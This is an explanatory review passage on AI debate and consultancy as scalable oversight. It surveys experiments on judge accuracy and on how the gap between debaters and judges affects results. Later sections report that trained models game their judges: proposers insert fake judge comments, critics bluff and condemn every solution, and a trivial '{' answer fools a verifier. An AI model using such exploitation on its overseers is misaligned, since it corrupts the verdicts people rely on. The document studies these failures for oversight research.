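When the debaters and the judge saw the same material, the results were mixed. GPT-3.5 judged more accurately with debate, by a margin that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged copies of itself. Khan and colleagues had the same difficulty in earlier trials. In those trials, debate lowered accuracy on nine of ten standard benchmarks when GPT-4 was both debater and judge, and a Claude 2 judge gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 models.

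Kenton and colleagues also repeated the Elo analysis with five debaters. On their scale, a 100-point lead means a 61% chance of winning, so their ratings aren't directly comparable with Khan and colleagues'. All five debaters had a truth advantage. On the tasks with a hidden text, this advantage grew slightly with overall persuasiveness, and judges were somewhat more accurate with stronger debaters. On the other text tasks, the ratings were closer together and showed no clear trend. Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly improving accuracy.

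These comparisons were less demanding than a full debate because the debaters in the Elo analysis gave only opening arguments and never replied to each other. Still, the results make it doubtful that the strong trend in the story experiments holds for debate in general.

The reasons for the wrong verdicts help explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Better debaters can't do much to help a judge that fails to follow a correct objection. When the debate is about a story the judge can't read, however, the judge often needs only to be shown the right passage.

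Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges would do better if developers trained them to judge debates, since standard training mostly teaches models to answer questions directly.

In open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it had chosen correctly or not. In open debate, where one of the debaters argues for the answer it prefers, judges were somewhat more likely to reject a correct choice, but much more likely to notice an incorrect one.

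On the tasks with a hidden text, open consultancy nevertheless gave higher accuracy overall. This can easily happen when the stronger model is usually right. If the model chooses correctly 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 90% but never catches a mistake, and catching mistakes matters more for supervision than overall accuracy does.

### Training debaters against copies of themselves

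Unlike best-of-N sampling, which selects from what a model would write anyway, training changes what the model writes. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to win two-round debates about stories hidden from the judge. An earlier attempt at debate training, which Ansh Radhakrishnan reported in 2023, hadn't significantly raised judge accuracy.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had trained on human verdicts. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though they were right only half the time. It was a much more capable model than the debaters, and was weaker only in that it hadn't read the story.

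The debater learned by *self-play*, arguing against copies of itself:

1. One copy wrote two alternative speeches for the same answer.
2. The debate continued separately from each speech, with the same copy again writing two alternatives in the second round.
3. At the end of each branch, the judge gave its confidence in that copy's answer.
4. Training made the speeches that led to higher confidence more likely.

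Arnesen and colleagues did this twice, each time collecting 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions. The training reward depended only on the judge's confidence, not on which answer was correct.

Before self-play, the model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself, and afterwards it won 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the starting model. This gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared on both easier and harder questions. Consultants given similar training also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not clearly change. The steep decline that Khan and colleagues saw in consultancy probably depended in part on a gullible judge, since this judge was less inclined to agree with everyone.

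Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. The accuracies are averages over different stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, written independently | 75% |
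| Debate | Speeches for both answers, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine points of accuracy that debate gains over single consultancy appear before either side can respond to the other. The last two might come from rebuttal, or from differences between models trained to debate and models trained as consultants. Judges were just as accurate after one-round debates, which allowed no rebuttal, as after two-round debates. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues also found that extra rounds didn't make model judges more accurate.

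The opponent in these experiments therefore helped mainly by presenting the evidence for the other answer. The experiments barely tested the opponent's job in a refereed game, which is to show the judge a false step in the other side's argument. Rebuttal may matter more when the debaters are skilled people. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

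Having an opponent also affected what the models learned. During training, debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted from the story. Consultants appeared to quote less, and by the end 98% of the quotations in their second speeches repeated those in their first. The debaters' improvement carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98 between the win rates the two judges gave them. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so much of what they had learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained with.

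### Conditions that the experiments held fixed

All the accuracy figures for debate come from matches between equally strong opponents. Accuracy can be much lower when the debater defending the correct answer is the weaker one. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, one Claude 2.1 debater beat the weakest version of GPT-3.5-Turbo in 86.5% of their debates, with each defending the correct answer half the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo won the other 13.5%. Even if all of those wins came when it was defending the correct answer, the judge would have been right in only 27% of the debates where it defended that answer, which is much worse than guessing.

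The debaters could also use verified quotations to prove what the story said. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. Kenton and colleagues doubt that such a tool would be available for many of the questions that people will need more capable systems to help them answer. A model's knowledge often comes from its training as a whole rather than from a passage it can cite.

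The judge always chose between two given answers, exactly one of which was correct, so one debater was always defending the truth. Outside an experiment, both answers might be wrong, or the question might rest on a false assumption. The choice of wrong answer also matters. In the story experiments, it was usually the one that careful readers had found most tempting, which gave the dishonest debater a plausible answer to defend.

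Finally, the debaters were models trained to be helpful and honest, and they sometimes admitted that their assigned answer was wrong, which made the correct verdict easy for the judge. Khan and colleagues repeatedly revised their instructions to reduce these admissions, but couldn't prevent them on some benchmarks outside the story task. Michael and colleagues saw a related effect with GPT-4 consultants. Judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because it lied clumsily. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Some of the truth advantage may therefore come from models' reluctance to lie or inexperience at it, which a model trained to deceive might not share.

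The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since changed the conditions, for example by using weaker judges or training debaters with reinforcement learning. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already held beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it with 70% accuracy after a debate and 60% after a consultancy.

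## What happens as the gap between debaters and judge widens

The main experiments in the previous section made the debaters stronger but kept the same judge, so the debaters' skill and their lead over the judge increased together. If the judge's accuracy rises, better arguments may have helped more than the wider gap hurt.

Suppose we could place debaters and judges on a single scale of ability.

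| Situation | Debaters | Judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Better debaters, same judge | 1,400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Same debaters, weaker judge | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| Better debaters and better judge | 1,400 | 1,200 | 200 |

The gap doubles in both the second row and the third, but accuracy could easily rise in one and fall in the other. Experiments can't measure the effect of the gap by itself, because widening it requires changing either the debaters or the judge. They can measure how accuracy responds to the changes in each row. Khan and colleagues tested the changes in the second row. A company that uses each generation of its models to judge the next would be doing something like the last row. To learn about the third and fourth rows, experimenters have to vary the judge or test many pairings of debaters and judges.

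### A stronger sender and a judge with no one to help

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), each of 15 language models checked solutions written by all 15, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. No opponent pointed out mistakes, so the setup resembles open consultancy without any conversation between judge and consultant.

As the models writing the solutions got stronger, the checkers became much worse at rejecting wrong solutions and only slightly better at accepting right ones. This may be because strong models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to spot. Strong models also tend to fail on harder problems, but that is a less likely explanation, because Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and how often checkers caught wrong answers to it. When GPT-4o filtered out the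 solutions it thought were wrong, the small model Gemma 2 9B closed about three quarters of the gap between its score and that of the larger Gemma 2 27B.

Better checkers helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where the checker's success rose steadily with its own ability to solve them. On easy problems the benefit levelled off, and on the hardest ones checking didn't improve much until the checker's ability passed a threshold. When strong models wrote the solutions, GPT-4o was sometimes hardly more useful as a checker than a model with 7 billion parameters.

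With a single sender, the judge catches mistakes less accurately when the sender improves or the judge gets worse. Debate is supposed to keep accuracy from falling as the debaters improve.

### Many judges paired with many debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how debate outcomes change as the gap between debaters and judge widens. They measured the general ability of 13 models by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In each debate, one model played both debaters and another played the judge. The judge won by picking the correct answer, so each model also got one rating for judging and another for debating.

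Engels and colleagues expect such ratings to follow a curve with three parts. The rating is low and flat for models too weak to play the game, rises in a straight line with general ability once they can play, and flattens again when they play as well as the game allows. The researchers saw all three parts in a simple counting game that has a perfect strategy. For the other games, they used a statistical criterion to decide which parts the data supported.

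In debates on questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Results were similar on two other question sets. On a fourth, made up of yes-or-no questions, both ratings were mostly flat.

In the Elo formula, the judge's chance of being right depends on the difference between its rating and the debaters' rating. If the debaters' rating stays constant as they become more capable, only the judge's ability matters. In the four situations above, accuracy would then stay the same with better debaters, fall with a weaker judge, and rise if both sides improved together. Engels and colleagues say they expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because debate is adversarial. A better model argues better for both the false answer and the true one, and here the two improvements seem to have cancelled out.

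This is more encouraging than the single-sender results, but less encouraging than the rising trend that Khan and colleagues found. However, each debater gets one rating for all judges, so if stronger debaters made capable judges more accurate and weak judges less accurate, the two effects could cancel out and the line would still look flat. There were also only 20 questions from each source, too few to detect small effects.

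Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to study *nested oversight*. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the target. The scheme works only if every step does, so its chance of success is

Pr(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the overseer's chance of winning one game. The researchers chose the number of steps that made this product as large as possible. For a target 400 points above the first overseer, which means that people would prefer the target's answers about 91% of the time, debate succeeded 51.7% of the time. The figures were 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding malicious code and 9.4% for a role-playing game in which an AI system tries to escape. All of these fell further for stronger targets.

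The 51.7% figure can combine the results of several steps, so it isn't the share of questions that a judge gets right. Two steps at 72% each would produce about the same figure as a single step at 51.7%. The comparison with the other games also makes debate look better than it should, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. Debate's success rate therefore levels off near 50% as the gap grows, however little the judge understands.

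The figure is also an extrapolation. The weakest and strongest models in the experiment were 274 points apart, so no judge faced debaters 400 points above it. Each step in the calculation is also a single game, whereas overseeing a real model would mean judging it on many questions, and mistakes at one step could affect the next.

### When a stronger critic helps

It is hard to tell from a website rating why a judge succeeds or fails. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so there was no information gap.

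One copy of the stronger model, the *proposer*, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the *critic*, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge heard from the proposer alone.

Judges who hear only the proposer tend to agree with it, which inflates their accuracy when it is usually right. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a score called *macro-F1*. If a judge accepts a of the correct solutions, rejects b of the incorrect ones and makes e mistakes in total, then

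macro-F1 = ½ × (2a/(2a + e) + 2b/(2b + e))

If 60 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution has a = 60, b = 0 and e = 40, and scores 37.5%. A judge who accepts 45 of the 60 correct solutions and rejects 30 of the 40 incorrect ones scores about 74%.

The last column of the table gives the share of reviewed verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own. The researchers reviewed only correct verdicts for this purpose.

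| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate in macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself (proposer alone, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
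| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last two results are consistent with no effect. Simpler instructions for the judge reduced the gain for the first pairing to 7.3 points, because the judge did better with them when it heard only the proposer.

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which judge benefited from debate. It was 8.5 points for the first pairing and 8.7 points for the gpt-oss models, but only the first judge gained. Elasky and colleagues argue that two other conditions matter.

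To help the judge, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A model that is better at solving problems isn't always better at this. In the gpt-oss pairing, the larger model was slightly worse than the smaller one at grading solutions, so it had nothing useful to add. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic was better by less than one point.

The judge must also check the critic's claims. The three judges that benefited worked through the problem themselves nearly every time. The gpt-oss judge checked most solutions when it heard only the proposer, but once a critic joined in, it usually just summarised the two sides' arguments.

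Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether the failure of one alone would be enough to spoil a debate. Elasky and colleagues describe the pattern as a hypothesis that fits five pairings. They also note that more capable models tend to do better on both conditions, which makes the conditions hard to separate from general ability.

The choice of score might also have favoured debate. Macro-F1 rewards judges for dividing their verdicts more evenly, and a critic could lead them to do that without improving their judgement. But this can't fully explain debate's advantage, because in the three successful pairings it lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

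#### The same debates with a stronger judge

For one pairing, Elasky and colleagues kept every transcript but changed the judge to Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Changing only the judge separates the judge's ability from the debaters' more cleanly than comparing different pairings does.

| What the judge had | Weaker judge (35B) | Stronger judge (122B) |
|---|---|---|
| The solution only | 66.1% | 80.1% |
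| The proposer's arguments | 69.2% | 80.5% |
| A debate | 83.3% | 83.7% |

Within this range, widening the gap by using a weaker judge barely lowered scores in debate. When judges heard only the proposer, the weaker one scored more than ten points below the stronger one. The benefit of debate over hearing only the proposer therefore grew from 3.3 points with the stronger judge to 14.0 with the weaker one.

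The critic's own grading ability probably limits how well the judge can score. In all three successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic's own grading score. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. Adding a second proposer, who wrote and defended a separate solution, did not reliably improve scores.

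A judge who copied the critic would therefore have done about as well. Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide whether to agree or disagree, which makes it more like a second examiner than an opponent. Trusting such a critic is a good policy as long as it gives its honest opinion. In the story experiments, one debater always had to defend the wrong answer, so a judge could not do well by trusting everyone. The proposer–critic format has the advantage of being closer to how a company might use a critic to grade a model's work, but the experiments don't show whether the same judges could resist a critic trying to mislead them.

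### People and small models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues kept that adversarial element and changed only the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics. One pair was about American policy on supersonic travel in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and no text was hidden from the judge.

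The judges were 507 people, spread over five versions of the experiment, and eight language models. They gave an answer before and after the debate. Among people who each judged one debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, though they became more confident.

The starting figure of 41.3% makes the improvement from debate look larger than it probably is. Across all versions, people's accuracy before the debate averaged about 48%, and there is no reason why this group should have known less than the others, so some of the rise may be due to chance. Another group, which later discussed the debate together, went from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading it, though this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A gain of about ten points seems a reasonable estimate. Answers given with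 a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were also more accurate, at 74% compared with 61% overall.

The models gave a much less consistent picture. The table shows those that judged without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
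| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma-3-4B's fall were statistically significant. Two other small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also became less accurate, though not significantly. In a further variation, Carro and colleagues told judges to start from a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly, but the researchers had also told the judges to stay in character, so it is hard to know what the change in their answers means.

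The researchers considered the gap widest for people and the small open models. These judges gained the most and lost the most from debate, so the size of the gap, at least as measured by benchmarks and general expertise, can't determine whether debate helps.

The results may differ partly because the people lacked knowledge of the topics, while Gemma-3-4B lacked skill at weighing arguments. Before the debate, Gemma-3-4B knew far more about these topics than the people did. Its accuracy fell by 25 points, so it must have switched from the right answer to the wrong one in at least a quarter of the debates. It ended near 50%, as one would expect of a judge that stopped relying on what it knew and couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones. The people had little prior knowledge to abandon, and seem to have weighed the arguments better. For them, the debate worked rather like the story experiments,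 where the debaters supply facts that the judge lacks.

The larger models often knew the answer already, which left little room for improvement. Carro and colleagues say this narrow gap may be one reason for their mixed results. They also didn't have experts check the statements. The questions required specialised knowledge but little reasoning, and a judge who can follow a dispute about facts, such as aviation history, may be unable to follow one that depends on reasoning, such as a dispute about a proof.

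Adding judges is another way to strengthen the weaker side. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Expanding panels of models from three to seven members made no reliable difference, perhaps partly because copies of one model share its mistakes.

### Judges who are too weak to settle the dispute

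If a judge can't follow an argument between experts, the experts could try to settle it before asking for a verdict. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions that two strong models had answered differently, one of them correctly. In the debate format, each model defended its original answer to the end. In *disagreement resolution*, the two models looked for the specific point on which they differed, and either could change its answer. Both formats ran for up to five turns.

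The judges, GPT-4o-mini and the same Gemma-3-4B that did badly in the previous experiment, were right about 20% of the time without help. With the debates they averaged 49.2%, about what they would have scored by choosing between the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution raised this to 62.1%. They averaged 57.0% when they read arguments the two models had written independently, so debate did worse than no interaction between the models.

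On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time after debates. Unless it often chose an answer that neither side defended, it must have been swayed towards the wrong side. The two debaters weren't equally good, and a judge who always believed the weaker one would have scored between 36% and 39% on these questions. The debates therefore tested the gap between the two debaters as well as the gap between the debaters and the judge.

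Jiang and colleagues also varied the judge while keeping one pair of experts fixed. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups. They suggest that stronger judges can learn from watching the experts argue, while weaker judges do better when given the result of the argument.

However, the weak judges added very little to that result. The experts agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy came almost entirely from them. Always choosing the better expert's answer in each pair would have been right about 65% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution was.

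Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts reason honestly, and say that if they don't, debate is about as vulnerable as their own method, disagreement resolution. That seems too generous to disagreement resolution, because two dishonest experts with the same aim could agree on a false answer, and the judge would accept it. In a debate, at least one side still has a reason to object. The experiment does show that some judges are so far behind the debaters that an honest debate gives them almost nothing they can use, even when one debater is right.

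### Rising, flat, or rising and then falling

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things. One can ask how accurate the judge is after a debate, or how much more accurate it is than it would have been without one. Let j be the judge's accuracy alone, c the accuracy it could reach by making full use of the debate, and v the share of that possible improvement it actually obtains. Then

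gain from debate = v × (c − j)

As the judge gets weaker, c − j grows, because the judge has more to learn from the debaters. But v will eventually shrink, because the judge becomes less able to check what they say. Here is an invented example with c fixed at 90%.

| Judge | Alone (j) | Share obtained (v) | Gain | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as able as the debaters | 85% | 100% | 5 points | 90% |
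| Somewhat weaker | 70% | 90% | 18 points | 88% |
| Much weaker | 55% | 20% | 7 points | 62% |

As the gap widens, the gain rises and then falls, while accuracy after the debate stays nearly flat at first and then drops. A researcher looking at the gain could correctly conclude from this table that debate works best with a moderate gap, even though accuracy after the debate is never better with a wider one.

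The real data look much like this when the judge varies. The re-judged Qwen debates match the first two rows, with nearly constant accuracy and a growing gain. Carro and colleagues suggest a similar reading of Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results, in which debate did little for judges that were much weaker than the debaters or identical to them. Gemma-3-4B did worse than the last row because v was negative, meaning it would have been more accurate if it had ignored the debate.

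Human judges fit this pattern less neatly. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, they had the most to learn and still made good use of the debates. The point where the curve turns down must therefore depend on how well the judge can check arguments, which someone who knows little about the subject can still do well. It presumably also depends on the question. Nobody has yet found the turning point for people on tasks such as long proofs or large programs, where checking is much harder.

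The evidence is different when the debaters improve and the judge stays the same. Accuracy rose in the story experiments, where the judge mainly needed to see the right passage. It rose only slightly or not at all in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, and Engels and colleagues' fitted lines are flat. None of these studies found that accuracy clearly fell as evenly matched debaters became stronger. But their debaters covered a fairly narrow range of strength, and accuracy could fall beyond it. If stronger debaters use arguments that the judge can't check, v will fall just as it does for a weaker judge.

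To locate such a downturn, researchers would have to repeat Zhou and colleagues' grid with debates, pairing many debaters with many judges, some of them human. That would still cover only gaps between existing systems. Kenton and colleagues (2026) warn that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, and that people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in different ways.

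## Debaters optimised against a judge's systematic errors

In most experiments so far, the debaters had little opportunity to learn what a particular judge gets wrong. Even Arnesen and colleagues trained theirs for just two rounds. Longer training gives a model many thousands of attempts to find a judge's systematic errors and learn to trigger them. *Judge exploitation* means winning verdicts this way instead of by being right.

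Some of these errors are crude. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven language models as judges of mathematics answers. One, trained to check answers, accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of the problems. Unlike cryptographic deception, this trick doesn't depend on a computationally hard problem, and a more careful judge can resist it. The strictest of the seven judges accepted each of the 14 tricks tested on at most 0.4% of problems.

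Exploiting a judge's errors can also push its accuracy well below chance, whereas indistinguishable messages leave it near 50%. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on school arithmetic problems, using the model's own verdicts as judge for the reward. The required answer format left little room for reasoning, so only about a fifth of the answers were right. After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share that were right did not change. Zhou's figures imply that the share of correct verdicts fell from about 48% to about 27%. Yet the judge could solve 93% of these problems when it worked them out itself.

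A model can learn to exploit a judge's error only if its answers sometimes trigger that error. For each trick, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model already used it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main training runs that led to exploitation, the trick with the highest product took hold first. In a further test, the judge accepted one trick 61% of the time and another 90%, but the model learned the first one sooner because it had started out using it more than three times as often. The researchers had deliberately taught the model to use these tricks occasionally. Without that teaching, the model almost never used them, and no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

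### Why a rising win rate can mislead

Suppose that a model writes solutions to problems and a judge accepts or rejects each one. During training, the model's accuracy, its win rate and the judge's accuracy can all move in different directions. If a is the share of the model's solutions that are correct, t the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and f the share of incorrect ones that it accepts, then

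win rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

judge accuracy = a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

The table gives invented figures for two ways that training might go.

| | Model's accuracy (a) | Correct solutions accepted (t) | Incorrect solutions accepted (f) | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% | 82% |
| The model learns to fool the judge | 60% | 95% | 80% | 89% | 65% |
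| The model improves, but a critic learns to fool the judge | 75% | 40% | 5% | 31% | 54% |

The model got better at the task only in the third row, but a developer who saw just the win rates would be pleased with the second row and worried by the third. Zhou's experiment resembles the second row.

### A better model and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues found a result similar to the third row in 2026. Kenton and colleagues (2026) compare that experiment with their own. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted or rejected it. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critic, and the critic responded last.

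The proposer became more accurate on problems it hadn't trained on. It ended up more accurate than a model trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on the true answers. The judge got worse. In the longer version, its accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version, it also learned to agree with the solution at first and denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge lost accuracy more slowly.

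The proposer could still improve because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. A critic who makes the judge harsher towards every solution lowers the average as well. The formula for the win rate, which is also the proposer's average reward, can be rewritten as

average reward = f + a × (t − f)

The proposer therefore gains by being right more often as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones (t > f). In the table's third row, the judge accepts only 40% of correct solutions but 5% of incorrect ones, so the proposer still gains from being accurate. If t and f were equal, training would give the proposer no signal about accuracy, and if f were larger, training would make it less accurate.

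The evidence is limited because the main comparison used only one random seed. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to fit a solution within that limit.

How much the judge's errors matter depends on what people do with the debates. Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a zealous defence lawyer and accept that it may lie as long as this improves the proposer's answers. But if someone used the debate itself to decide whether to trust a particular answer, a judge that rejected most correct answers would be useless.

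### Training with and without a critic

In their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues (2026) kept the judge reliable for much longer. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems correctly on its own. The trained model started slightly below this and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison where they trained the model on them directly.

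| Source of the reward | Trained model's peak accuracy | Judge's reliability during training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | No judge involved |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers, though this amounts to only two percentage points. More importantly, the critic kept accuracy close to its peak as training continued. Without it, accuracy fell after the peak while the model's reward kept rising. Developers who lacked the true answers would see only the reward and wouldn't know when to stop.

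Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, it gives a low score to a judge who accepts everything.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the proposer trained against a critic, it didn't learn to insert fake comments, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

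#### A critic that wins too easily

The critic was harder to control than the proposer. In the early runs without a word limit, the critic nearly always won and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If a critic wins whether or not the solution is correct, t and f are both close to zero, so the proposer learns almost nothing. This may be why accuracy collapsed in these runs but rose in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, where the judge presumably still accepted correct solutions more often than incorrect ones.

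Limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words restored the balance between it and the proposer. At 150 words, the critic turned to bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated again, but the proposer's accuracy held up. However, such limits may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think the critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the proposer must write one that survives any attack. They also expect debate training with current models to lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

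Asking the critic to be honest didn't help. Kenton and colleagues told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because its reward depended only on winning. It behaved the same way when they told it to make the strongest case against every solution.

In another test, they rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved slowly, even though it learned to identify correct solutions accurately when they rewarded it for that instead. The judge was apparently easier to mislead with false objections than to persuade of the truth.

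#### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this judge even faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer answer the critic slowed it further. With this extra round, the trained model became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critic alone. The extra round made no difference with the normal judge, which already resisted exploitation with a critic alone.

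The debates were less encouraging than the accuracy figures. With the weakened judge, the critic relied on bluffs, made-up quotations and capital letters, and the proposer answered in the same style. The exchange somehow still led the judge to pay more attention to the mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues also told the players to mislead the judge. The proposer at first gave wrong answers on purpose, but it soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at a similar level as before. When the critic was also told to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. This is a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be much harder to correct than one following a prompt.

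### Whether the critic itself needs to improve

In preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't train alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic. Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in 2026. They used best-of-N sampling instead of training, so that they could strengthen each player separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B judged them all. This cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

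They first selected the solutions that the judge rated most highly, without using a critic. On visual logic puzzles, this raised the proposer's accuracy by about 20 points. On programming problems, the selected solutions won more often but were less likely to be correct, so selection was exploiting the judge's errors.

Adding an ordinary critic reversed the damage on programming problems and also helped on formal proofs, where the proposer had to write a proof that a computer could check. Letting the proposer reply helped further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. The proposer's extra thinking time explained the benefit of debate on the proofs, but not on the other two tasks.

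Picking the most damaging of several critiques, instead of using an ordinary one, did not detectably change the proposer's accuracy on any of the three tasks, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's ratings over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the most damaging one. The critic may therefore help mainly by providing information about the solution, which becomes more reliable with more critiques, rather than by applying adversarial pressure.

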